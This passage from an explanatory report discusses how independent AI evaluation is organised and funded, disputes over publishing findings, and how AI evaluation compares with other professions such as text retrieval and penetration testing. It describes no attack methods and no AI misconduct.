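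The companies and outside evaluators soon disagreed about what evaluators could make public. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 13 October on this dispute, which accompanied the industry's call for independent reviews.

The case for restricting publication is that an embedded evaluator sees trade secrets, security weaknesses and details that could help an attacker. A company that expects all of this to be published will show evaluators less. Brundage and colleagues would allow auditors to publish redacted summaries while giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

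Unless evaluators can publish their findings, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to release. The company could quote a favourable sentence and leave out the finding that followed it. A confidential report may still lead the company to fix a fault, but it gives the public no reason to trust the result. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field was "quite poor overall right now".

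Kalkar and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company and an oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would receive a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. The company could correct factual errors and dispute findings, but not suppress them, and unresolved disputes would stay on the record. This would protect most secrets, but it depends on someone other than the company deciding what counts as a secret. Until such a body exists, evaluators could insist on a simpler term, the right to state publicly that a company had removed or blocked a finding, without revealing the finding.

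OpenAI dismissed three employees in early October. The company told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Whoever is right, embedded evaluators will learn much less if employees think talking to them is risky.

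Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had settled the matter by mid-October. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details within weeks. In an update on 15 October, Anthropic promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues call vague. They found no consensus on how much to protect companies' proprietary information. Governments may end up deciding. Jefferson Public Radio reported that a group of experts would advise California's governor in November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate AI audit.

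### Who designs the test and who runs it

When developers and evaluators in San Francisco or London disagree, their organisations can at least run their own tests, which many people who contribute to evaluations elsewhere cannot do. Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for AI Security and Access, and the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg studied how much control these contributors have (Adan et al., November 2026).

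Control over an evaluation can be divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. It includes both setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, and contributing tasks or languages under rules that someone else has set. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the evaluation needs. Combining the two gives four configurations.

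| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator leads the design | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence |
| Others lead the design | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |

In an extractive collaboration, local people supply data, translations or some of the tasks for a test that others control. In dependent innovation, local people design the test but need someone else's resources to run it. An evaluator with constrained independence can both design and run tests, but on a limited budget. Execution without design means running tests that others designed, as the EU AI Office did in an international exercise.

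#### Twelve African projects

The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They started with more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely, and kept 12 projects with enough public documentation. Three researchers coded each project separately, using the same written definitions, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They used descriptive categories because numerical scores would have suggested more precision than the documents could support.

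Four projects were extractive collaborations, five were cases of dependent innovation, and three had constrained independence. In one extractive case, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions received co-author credit for collecting images, but no African institution designed the evaluation or analysed the results.

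AfroBench, a set of tests covering 64 African languages, is an example of dependent innovation because African researchers led the design but relied on temporary credits from two providers to run it. Projects that African researchers led without controlling the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Only two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, had a grant for computing, and the South African project SAfriSenti used its university's hardware with some rented cloud computing.

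Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. With twelve projects, it is also a pattern in the documents rather than a statistical result. Two projects did not run models; one criticised an existing medical benchmark and the other reviewed published research. The researchers checked that all three African configurations would still have examples without these two.

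Adan and colleagues' treatment of funding deserves more debate. They count a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count free credits from a cloud company as partial control at best. This makes sense for judging whether a team can finish its work. Bak-Coleman's criticism concerns a longer period, in which an evaluator who hopes for another grant may avoid offending the donor. A project could therefore score highly for independence even if its evaluator has this reason to avoid offending the donor.

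#### Kenya's part in the joint tests

The pattern in Africa might simply reflect a shortage of money. To check, Adan and colleagues also coded the role that each of the ten members of the international network of government institutes played in the network's three published joint testing exercises. The United States missed one exercise, which left 29 records.

In the February 2025 exercise on languages, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for annotators and led the analysis. Kenya annotated the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Kenya did more in the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, where its staff built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute outside the leadership contributed new tasks. But according to the reports, the lead ran Kenya's tasks, and it also supplied the scoring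 methods. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that made substantial contributions to the design, only Kenya has no documented record of running models.

Kenya's work still brought local risks into an international test, and its staff received credit as co-authors. But an institute that has never run its own tasks may not be able to repeat them when a new model comes out, and the public reports give Kenya no explicit right to reuse them.

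Poverty alone does not explain the division. Canada, a rich country, also had no documented part in running models in any of the three exercises. It translated and annotated answers, and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Perhaps both countries agreed to specialise. The published reports don't show whether they did, and may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so either country may have run models without the reports recording it. Two of the exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the joint tests are not a fully separate check on the first result.

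The agents exercise gives a practical reason to care who controls the scoring. The automatic judge, a model that marked the answers, was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan evaluators were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the judge. The records do not show that this division of work caused the errors. Organisers of future exercises could let each institute check the judge in its own languages before anyone relies on the scores.

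Adan and colleagues go further and recommend that each participant lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring, and run models directly. Each participant should also be free to publish separately and keep using the tasks it helped to build. The researchers plan to interview Kenyan and Canadian staff, which would show whether the institutes wanted these powers and could use them.

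### Matching remedies to problems

#### Pooled funding

Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose a qualified evaluator for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages, whatever it found. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or too little expertise, but could not pick a replacement. This addresses the risk that developers will shop around for a favourable result.

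Companies have to be required to pay for evaluation. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, is funded through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. The first instalment was $130 million over six years, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. By contrast, American drug companies have had to pay fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their products.

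The fund would probably be affordable. If ten developers each had ten embedded evaluators at $400,000 a person, the total would be $40 million a year, or $4 million per developer. That is less than 1% of annual revenue for any company large enough to fall under the Illinois audit law.

A fund would not stop evaluators from hoping for jobs at the companies they assess, or end Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. To cover Accenture, the rule would also have to apply to firms that help sell a developer's products. The fund's administrator could also become a new source of shared assumptions. If it paid only for tests of catastrophic risks, every evaluator who wanted work would specialise in them.

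#### Legal protection

A safe harbour is a promise that researchers who follow agreed rules will not face certain penalties. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one can stop a company from closing their accounts. Both are mainly useful to third parties who test public models without a contract. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop broadly agreed that these researchers need more of this protection. Part 2 (2024) reports that the researcher Deb Raji, speaking at the same workshop, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the obstacles AI auditors face.

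The protection needs conditions. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless ones remain liable for harm. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would go further and give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Victims of an incompetent audit could then have nobody to compensate them.

Safe harbours protect evaluators from being sued or banned, but they do not give anyone access to an unreleased model or stop a developer from declining to renew a contract. They also would not protect a developer's own employees who speak to outside evaluators. Lawmakers would need to pass whistleblower protection that covers those conversations.

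#### Public computing resources

Publicly funded computers would help evaluators who can design a test but cannot afford to run it. They would help most with models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because evaluators could run and repeat tests without the developer's permission. For a closed model, evaluators would still have to send questions through the company's service, and the company could restrict or withdraw access.

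The African projects also did not always lack computing power. The Barcelona ultrasound study ran on a single consumer graphics card. Sunbird's study of how much speech data a model needs used about 20 hours on a high-end processor, which would cost about $60 at $3 an hour. According to Adan and colleagues, the African hospitals lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. A grant for computers would not have changed their role of supplying scans. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computers of its own, so the same grant could help it a great deal if it also had direct access to the models.

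How long funding lasts matters as much as how large it is. All twelve projects relied on temporary resources, and IrokoBench, another set of tests for African languages, had to combine five short-term sources. An institute that needs to check each new model would gain more from a modest budget guaranteed for five years than from a large one that runs out after a single project.

#### Guaranteed access

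A legal right to access would do the most to weaken developers' leverage, because evaluators would no longer need to please a company to see its next model. The law would have to specify a minimum time and kind of access, or a developer could comply by offering four days. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down in advance what they need and why. An independent arbitrator would settle disagreements, much as the EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms propose alternatives when researchers ask for their data. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not get a favorable report by withholding information.

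If only officially designated organisations qualify for access rights, those rights could favour established evaluators, who come disproportionately from the circles that Bogen and her co-authors describe. A law could reserve some access for newcomers who work with an experienced team, and require strict security for the most dangerous models.

#### Different questions

None of these four remedies alone would change what evaluators look for. A well-paid evaluator with full access, legal protection and ample computing power may still run the same tests as everyone else. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would set aside grants for new entrants and shared methods, and part of that money could go to evaluations that applicants design themselves. For example, a hospital in Kampala might test whether a model gives safe advice in Luganda, and a bank's fraud team might test how well it imitates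 a customer.

Some of these proposals would be technically weak, so experienced evaluators would have to help with elicitation and scoring. But the evaluators should not make the final funding decisions, because they would tend to choose proposals about the questions they already ask. A panel with a majority from other fields could make those decisions, after the evaluators had advised it on whether each test would work.

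## How a technical specialism matures, and how far AI evaluation has come

Officials in California have to decide which evaluators have enough technical expertise, and developers in Europe have to find qualified ones. Both tasks would be easier if AI evaluation were an established specialism with agreed methods and a usual way to train. Sociologists have studied how other fields became established. Harold Wilensky examined the order in which occupations acquire schools, associations and licences. Nicholas Mullins studied how scattered researchers become an organised specialty, and Andrew Abbott studied how professions compete for the same work.

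### The order in which professions form

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical process by which the established professions had developed. The usual order is:

1. People start doing the work full time.
2. They set up training schools, which move into universities if they did not begin there.
3. They form associations, usually local ones before a national one.
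4. They campaign for laws that reserve the work, or the job title, for people with a licence or certificate.
5. They adopt a formal code of ethics.

Each step makes the next one easier. Full-time practitioners need successors, so they teach. Teachers and their graduates have a shared training to defend, so they form an association, which can then lobby for licensing.

Wilensky thought that a profession needs more than a licence. Its members must also have expertise that they exercise independently and a commitment to serve others before themselves. Wilensky (1980) later noted in *This Week's Citation Classic* that working in a bureaucracy weakens this commitment more than it threatens independence, while attention to clients weakens colleagues' control over one another. The problem with clients would arise in AI evaluation if evaluators cared more about a developer's opinion than about other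 evaluators' opinions.

Wilensky considered his most original point to be that a profession has the best claim to its work if its knowledge is neither so vague that laypeople think they already have it nor so narrow that someone could easily program it. Such knowledge comes partly from books and partly from supervised practice. Much of AI evaluation fits this description, since people learn to find faults in transcripts mainly by doing it beside someone experienced. Running a fixed benchmark does not fit, because software can already do most of it.

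The sequence describes how successful professions developed, but other occupations may have taken the same steps and failed, so following it does not guarantee success. Wilensky expected very few occupations to gain the authority of medicine or law. He was astonished by how many leaders of professional associations read the article and asked him how to achieve professional status, and he declined to advise them.

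### How a research specialty grows

Most scientific specialties never require a licence to practise. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) traced molecular biology to the "phage group", researchers who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria founded the group in the early 1940s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*.

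Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out the four stages of Mullins's model:

- **Loose group.** A few scientists come to see a problem in a new way. They may not know one another, they have other commitments, and they are not yet training groups of students.
- **Network.** Pairs and threes discuss their work regularly, write papers together and recruit others. Without an early success, development usually stops here.
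- **Cluster.** Researchers gather around leading figures at one or a few institutions, normally three or more people with doctorates and some students. They think of themselves as a group, and outsiders often know it by name.
- **Specialty.** Institutions create jobs in the field and have a regular process for training and recruiting people to fill them. Former students spread the work elsewhere, and the close community weakens.

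Mullins followed this process by looking at who discussed current research with whom, who wrote papers together, who trained whom, and who shared a laboratory. He thought most groups failed. A group needs money, an organiser and somewhere to train students, but he suspected that it mattered most whether its members had a guiding theory or simply moved from one problem to the next.

A model of one group growing into a whole field can leave out how separate groups came together, as they did in molecular biology. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes an international network that formed around several centres after the Second World War. These included the phage group, with its annual course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York State, and a British Medical Research Council unit.

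### How professions compete

Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that nobody can explain a profession's history by studying that profession alone. Professions compete for control of kinds of work, which he called jurisdictions. A profession claims a problem by offering a way to diagnose it, reason about it and treat it. American psychiatrists, for example, took over many of the personal problems people had brought to the clergy.

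Competing professions make their claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and they can succeed in one while failing in another. Abstract knowledge is a great advantage because a profession can apply a general theory to new problems. Few contests end with a single winner. One profession may work under another's supervision, two may divide the work, or one may supply the ideas while another does the work.

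In Abbott's account, it is mainly occupations that compete for work, but employers also have a lot of influence over who does it. *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) describes how research has turned towards the organisations that employ experts, particularly professional service firms. A large accountancy firm can hire lawyers and data scientists and win a contract whichever profession has the better claim to the work. Employers matter even more in AI evaluation, because developers employ many of the evaluators and decide which outsiders can access an unreleased model.

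### Text retrieval: a community built on shared tests

In 1992 the US standards institute, NIST, held the first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), with support from the Defense Department's research agency. Until then, researchers had usually tested search software on a few thousand documents, often with different measures, so they could not easily tell whose methods worked best or whether any would work on large collections. TREC gave 25 groups the same collection of about 740,000 documents and the same search topics.

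Scoring a search requires knowing which documents are relevant. Checking every document against 50 topics would have taken 37 million judgements, so NIST used a shortcut called pooling. Each group submitted a ranked list for each topic, NIST merged the top of every list, and its assessors read only the merged pool. If 25 groups each contribute their top 100 documents, the pool has at most 2,500 documents per topic, or 125,000 in total, which is about 300 times less reading. But documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, so a later system could lose marks for finding relevant documents that the contributing groups had missed.

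TREC's organisers also tested their own method. Ellen Voorhees of NIST had additional assessors judge the same documents. She reported in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* that any two assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. But the ranking of the search systems hardly changed when she switched assessors. This was good evidence that TREC could show which system was better, even though its absolute scores depended on who judged the documents.

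By NIST's account, search systems became about twice as effective in TREC's first six years. Entry was easy because teams needed working software but no certificate, and 93 groups took part in 2003. The government paid for the documents and the judging, which no single university could have afforded. In a 2010 study for NIST, RTI International estimated that each dollar invested in TREC had produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for researchers. The estimate depends on what people said they would have done without TREC, so it is much less certain than the decimals suggest.

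Shared tests did not guarantee continued progress. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues examined a decade of papers that used TREC collections. Many claimed significant improvements, but these were over weak systems, and the best results showed no clear upward trend after 1998.

#### What AI evaluators could borrow

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. TREC could publish its collections for others to reuse, but an AI model may memorise public test questions during training. Search tests also contain nothing dangerous. TREC's participants wanted to know how good their systems were, whereas an AI developer may have to delay a profitable product after a bad result. Most importantly, TREC compared software and did not assess the competence of the people testing it.

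Pooling findings could still help to compare evaluators. Suppose ten teams spend two weeks looking for ways around the safeguards on the same model, and an organiser verifies everything they find. If the teams find 40 different methods between them and one team finds 12 of those, that team has found at most 30% of the methods that exist, because all ten teams may have missed some.

Biologists use a similar calculation to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 20 methods, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

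20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25, so the formula suggests that about five remain. The formula assumes that the teams search independently. If they share training and blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. An organiser could check for this by adding a team from another field and seeing whether the estimate rises.

### Penetration testing: exams that led to government work

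A penetration tester breaks into a client's computers, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. By the early 2000s CESG, the information-security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, was approving companies for this work under a scheme called CHECK. Public bodies with sensitive systems hired companies from its list. A qualified team leader had to run each test, and testers needed security clearances. The National Cyber Security Centre, another part of GCHQ, took over the scheme in 2016.

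CREST, a non-profit industry body, began in 2006 with its own exams and company accreditation. The government accepted a pass in certain exams from CREST and some rival bodies as evidence of technical skill for CHECK work. In the practical papers, candidates attack a specially built network within a time limit, which is much closer to the real job than a multiple-choice exam about security.

The arrangement set a minimum standard for government work that other buyers could also rely on. In 2014, for instance, the Bank of England started a programme that used CREST-accredited companies to test major financial firms. But passing the exams shows only that a tester can find weaknesses in a practice network, not that certified testers find more weaknesses in real networks than uncertified testers do.

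The route into testing became clearer but slower. CREST's guidance suggests around 6,000 hours of experience for its registered tester exam and 10,000 for the certified level, or five to six years of full-time work. Junior testers can work under a team leader while they gain that experience. The top exams cost more than £1,000, and companies also have to pay for preparation, clearances and retakes. These costs are hardest on new firms. Accepting rival exams at least prevented any one body from setting the price of entry alone.

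Practical exams can leak, just as benchmarks can. In 2020, documents that appeared to contain inside information about CREST's exams circulated online, and CREST opened an investigation. An exam that reuses a few networks needs new networks regularly.

Penetration testing developed in a different order from Wilensky's. GCHQ approved testing companies before CREST existed and began certifying master's degrees in cybersecurity only in 2014. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for the whole profession, launched in 2021. Government demand therefore helped create the training and the professional bodies.

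AI evaluation may develop in the same way, but it lacks some of the conditions that made CHECK work. A penetration tester who breaks into a network has proved that a weakness exists, and the client can fix it and ask for a retest. An evaluator who reports that a model could help someone make a weapon is making a prediction that nobody can safely test in full. The client's incentives also differ. A hospital that orders a penetration test suffers if the tester misses something, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company that built it. Thousands of British organisations might buy a penetration test, but the world has only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI evaluator has much more to lose by upsetting one.

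### Lessons from other industries

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight case studies of testing in fields such as cybersecurity, medical devices and genome editing. Independent academic and industry experts wrote the case studies, which Microsoft published separately. The white paper adds Microsoft's own synthesis, a survey of groups working on evaluation, and recommendations for policymakers. Microsoft develops AI and would have to follow many of the rules it comments on, so its recommendations deserve more caution than the case studies do.

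The field that AI is compared with can determine which lessons policymakers draw. A medical device has an intended use, so a regulator can ask for evidence that it works safely for that use. Genome editing is a technique with many uses, and a general-purpose AI model is more like the technique than the device. People who compare AI with medical devices will tend to favour approval before release, while those who compare it with genome editing will lean towards regulating each use. Cybersecurity suggests a third approach, continuous testing, because attackers keep changing their methods. Microsoft and everyone who hopes to sell evaluations have a commercial interest in which comparison policymakers choose.

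### Six traditions

Whether AI evaluation is maturing also depends on whether it is a single field. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) classifies more than 125 papers by their aims, methods and who did the work, and identifies six traditions, which it calls paradigms.

| Tradition | Main question | Typical method | Papers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Benchmarking | Which system performs better? | The same tasks for every system | 72 |
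| Evals | Could the system cause harm? | Adversarial testing | 13 |
| Construct-oriented | What abilities explain its results? | Statistical models from psychology | 15 |
| Exploratory | Why does it behave this way? | Experiments designed around a hypothesis | 18 |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people use it? | Trials with human participants | 4 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Within what limits is it reliable? | Formal proofs and tests of extreme cases | 10 |

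"Evals" here means only the part of model evaluation that deals with safety and occasionally fairness. This tradition accounts for about a tenth of the papers, and many of the evaluators that governments now want belong to it.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. A benchmarker would compare several models on the same 500 questions, and a red-teamer from the evals tradition would try to provoke a fatal recommendation. A psychologist might measure arithmetic and reading separately to see which one limits the model. An exploratory researcher who had noticed mistakes with children's doses would design cases to find the cause. A clinical researcher would give the model to some wards and compare their errors with those on other wards, while a safety engineer might try to prove that the software could never display a dose above a set limit. All six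 could do their work well and still disagree about whether the model was good enough.

Even the word "capability" causes confusion. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests for deciding whether a model is safe to release, while businesses mean tests of whether a model can do a job. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" for both measuring a model's capabilities and identifying its risks.

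The table has 132 entries, but its percentages imply a total of 126 or 127 papers, so at most about six papers belong to more than one tradition. This supports the paper's claim that the traditions are isolated, but less strongly than it might seem, because the researchers deliberately looked for varied work and chose categories that would distinguish it. The counts therefore do not show how common each approach is. The researchers also grouped papers by their characteristics, whereas Mullins's approach would require information about who cites or works with whom. A study of citations and shared authors could show whether benchmarkers and red-teamers ignore each other's work or simply write different kinds of papers.

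José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, leads the Valencia programme that teaches several of these approaches together. He has a professional interest in bringing the traditions closer, but the programme shows that one person can learn the basics of several.

### Is there a common science of measurement?

The strongest argument for treating AI evaluation as one specialism is that all its branches have to measure something. *Reality Check* proposes a separate evaluation community that would combine machine learning, the social sciences and metrology, the science of measurement. Metrology provides precise definitions and ways to estimate the uncertainty of a result with several sources of error. Five of the paper's 20 authors work at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, so they too are claiming part of the work for their own field.

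Psychometrics offers a more specific tool. A simple benchmark reports that a model answered 70% of questions correctly, which does not reveal how it would do on harder ones. A psychometric model separates the test-taker's ability, θ, from the difficulty of a question, b. In one of the simplest versions, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If an AI model gets 70% of questions right when their difficulty is 0, its estimated ability is about 0.85. The formula then predicts a score of about 34% on questions with a difficulty of 1.5. An evaluator can test this prediction by asking the model those questions. If the model scores 60% instead, either the difficulty ratings are wrong or what is difficult for the model differs from what was difficult for the people whose answers produced the ratings.

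The second possibility is a serious problem for AI. Burden and colleagues warn that theories from human psychology may not suit general-purpose systems. A student who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add, but a language model may fail at tasks much easier than those it has mastered. Psychometricians therefore cannot simply transfer their methods to AI.

A shared science would also leave a lot of work to specialists in each kind of risk. For now, AI evaluation looks like several specialisms with a common core in experimental design, statistics and the behaviour of language models. It would become more of a single field if specialists regularly used each other's methods, for example if red-teamers used a psychometric model to help predict which safeguards would fail.

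### Rival claims to the work

Abbott's theory suggests looking at which profession benefits from each definition of evaluation. Auditors are the natural choice if an evaluation is mainly an inspection of a company, while security testers have the advantage if it is an attack. Psychometricians do best when the problem is interpreting scores, and machine-learning researchers when it is getting a model to perform.

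Auditors have the strongest legal position. They already have professional standards, which California lets licensed accountants rely on, and the Illinois audits resemble their existing work. They are weak at judging the quality of a developer's tests.

Security testers have an established method and customers who already pay for it. They are also used to thinking like an attacker, which many machine-learning researchers are not. The EU AI Office chose consultancies with cybersecurity staff for its work on cyberattacks, which supports the case for using security testers to evaluate AI. Their experience is less useful when the harm involves no attacker, as when a hiring tool rejects older applicants without anyone intending it.

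Psychometricians have a good claim to the theory but little control over the jobs. This fits Abbott's account of one profession supplying ideas to another. The arrangement may work well if evaluators learn enough psychometrics to use the ideas properly, as some did in Valencia, rather than borrowing only the vocabulary and calling every benchmark score an "ability".

Machine-learning researchers do most AI evaluation today. They understand how prompts, tools and training affect a model, and developers find it easiest to work with people who share their background. The researchers' weakness is that they built many of the benchmarks whose meaning is now disputed.

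Different professions will probably share the work of evaluating AI models, so it is important to decide who signs the report. An accountancy firm might hire a machine-learning specialist to check a developer's tests, but then issue a general opinion that hides the specialist's doubts. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the specialist to sign the technical findings separately. Insurers already do something similar when an actuary gives a formal opinion on whether they have set aside enough money for claims.

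Groves and colleagues found that people in AI assurance broadly agree that its purpose is to check claims about the performance and risk of AI systems and the organisations behind them. They conclude that the field still needs a defined scope, agreed skills and core practices before it can become a profession. Such a broad purpose allows different groups to take part, but it does not establish which of them is competent to do a particular job.

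### How far AI evaluation has come

Wilensky's sequence makes the field look surprisingly advanced for one in which the first specialised group began only in 2022.

| Step | AI evaluation in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Full-time work | A few hundred people at non-profits and government institutes |
| University training | One pilot diploma with 40 places |
| Association | The AI Evaluator Forum, founded by eight organisations |
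| Legal recognition | EU Code of Practice and several US state laws, with the main US duties starting in 2028 or 2029 |
| Code of conduct | AEF-1, a voluntary standard |

Several of these entries are weaker than the steps Wilensky had in mind. The AI Evaluator Forum coordinates organisations, so it cannot expel an individual evaluator for bad work as a medical or legal association might. A single diploma course is not settled university training. The laws mostly create demand for evaluations and do not reserve the work for people who have passed an exam.

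Evaluation of frontier models for dangerous abilities fits Mullins's description of a cluster. It has a common name, well-known leaders, a few centres in London and California, and trainees who learn by working with those leaders. Some trainees have since founded new organisations, which is how a successful cluster starts to spread. But it is not yet a specialty, because most people still enter through short fellowships, contract work or a doctorate in another subject. Institutions have created jobs in the field but not yet a regular way to train people for them.

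Mullins would also ask whether the field has a theory. According to UK AISI, members of the international network agree that evaluators should check the quality of their results and report uncertainty, among other things, which is sensible in almost any science. The network has not settled whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing an evaluator measures could lead to real harm. Without such an explanation, evaluators can produce many accurate scores without knowing which of them matter.

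Members also agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but they do not yet know how best to do it. This is a large gap because people use whole systems, and a model may behave differently once a company gives it a search engine, a bank account or access to patients' records.

Other parts of AI evaluation are at different stages. Benchmarking is easily the most established, with decades of shared practice, although saturation and memorised questions are now major problems. Research on AI's real-world effects has good methods from medicine and social science but few studies so far. TEVV offers guarantees for some well-understood systems but little for large language models.

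### When the law comes first

AI evaluation is gaining legal recognition before its training is settled or its methods are validated. The EU's Code of Practice appeared in 2025, before the forum or the Valencia diploma existed. Illinois passed its audit requirement within months of the first diploma course. The methods are further behind than the training, because the agreement among government institutes mostly covers how to conduct and report a test, not whether its results predict harm.

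This order may work. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed expected a profession to develop mainly through regulation and market demand, and universities have little reason to offer a degree that does not lead to a job. CHECK shows that a government can create demand first and still end up with rigorous exams and more organised training. The danger is that, in the meantime, officials will require whatever is easiest to verify, such as professional membership, years of experience or a written procedure.

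Such criteria would favour occupations that already meet them. Accountants and established consultancies could then gain legal control of the work before anyone had shown that they were best at it. Evaluators with stronger technical skills might end up as their subcontractors. Officials could avoid deciding too early who controls the work by specifying the kind of finding that each group can certify and reviewing the rules every few years.

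Regulators also need a way to learn from the evaluations they require. A regulator could collect full reports in confidence, ask evaluators to make specific predictions, and compare these with what happens after release. For example, an evaluator might predict that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to bypass a safeguard would succeed. If one in 100 attempts by users later succeeds, the regulator has evidence that the evaluator's method underestimates this risk, which a certificate could not provide. Rare catastrophes would provide too little evidence to test predictions this way, but common failures could show which methods and teams are unreliable.

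A study comparing benchmark scores with the results of a human trial might take a year, so researchers who started in early 2027 could finish before the first Illinois audits in January 2028. They would have validated one benchmark for one kind of risk. Developers would probably have replaced the tested models by then, so the researchers would need to repeat at least part of the study on the new ones.
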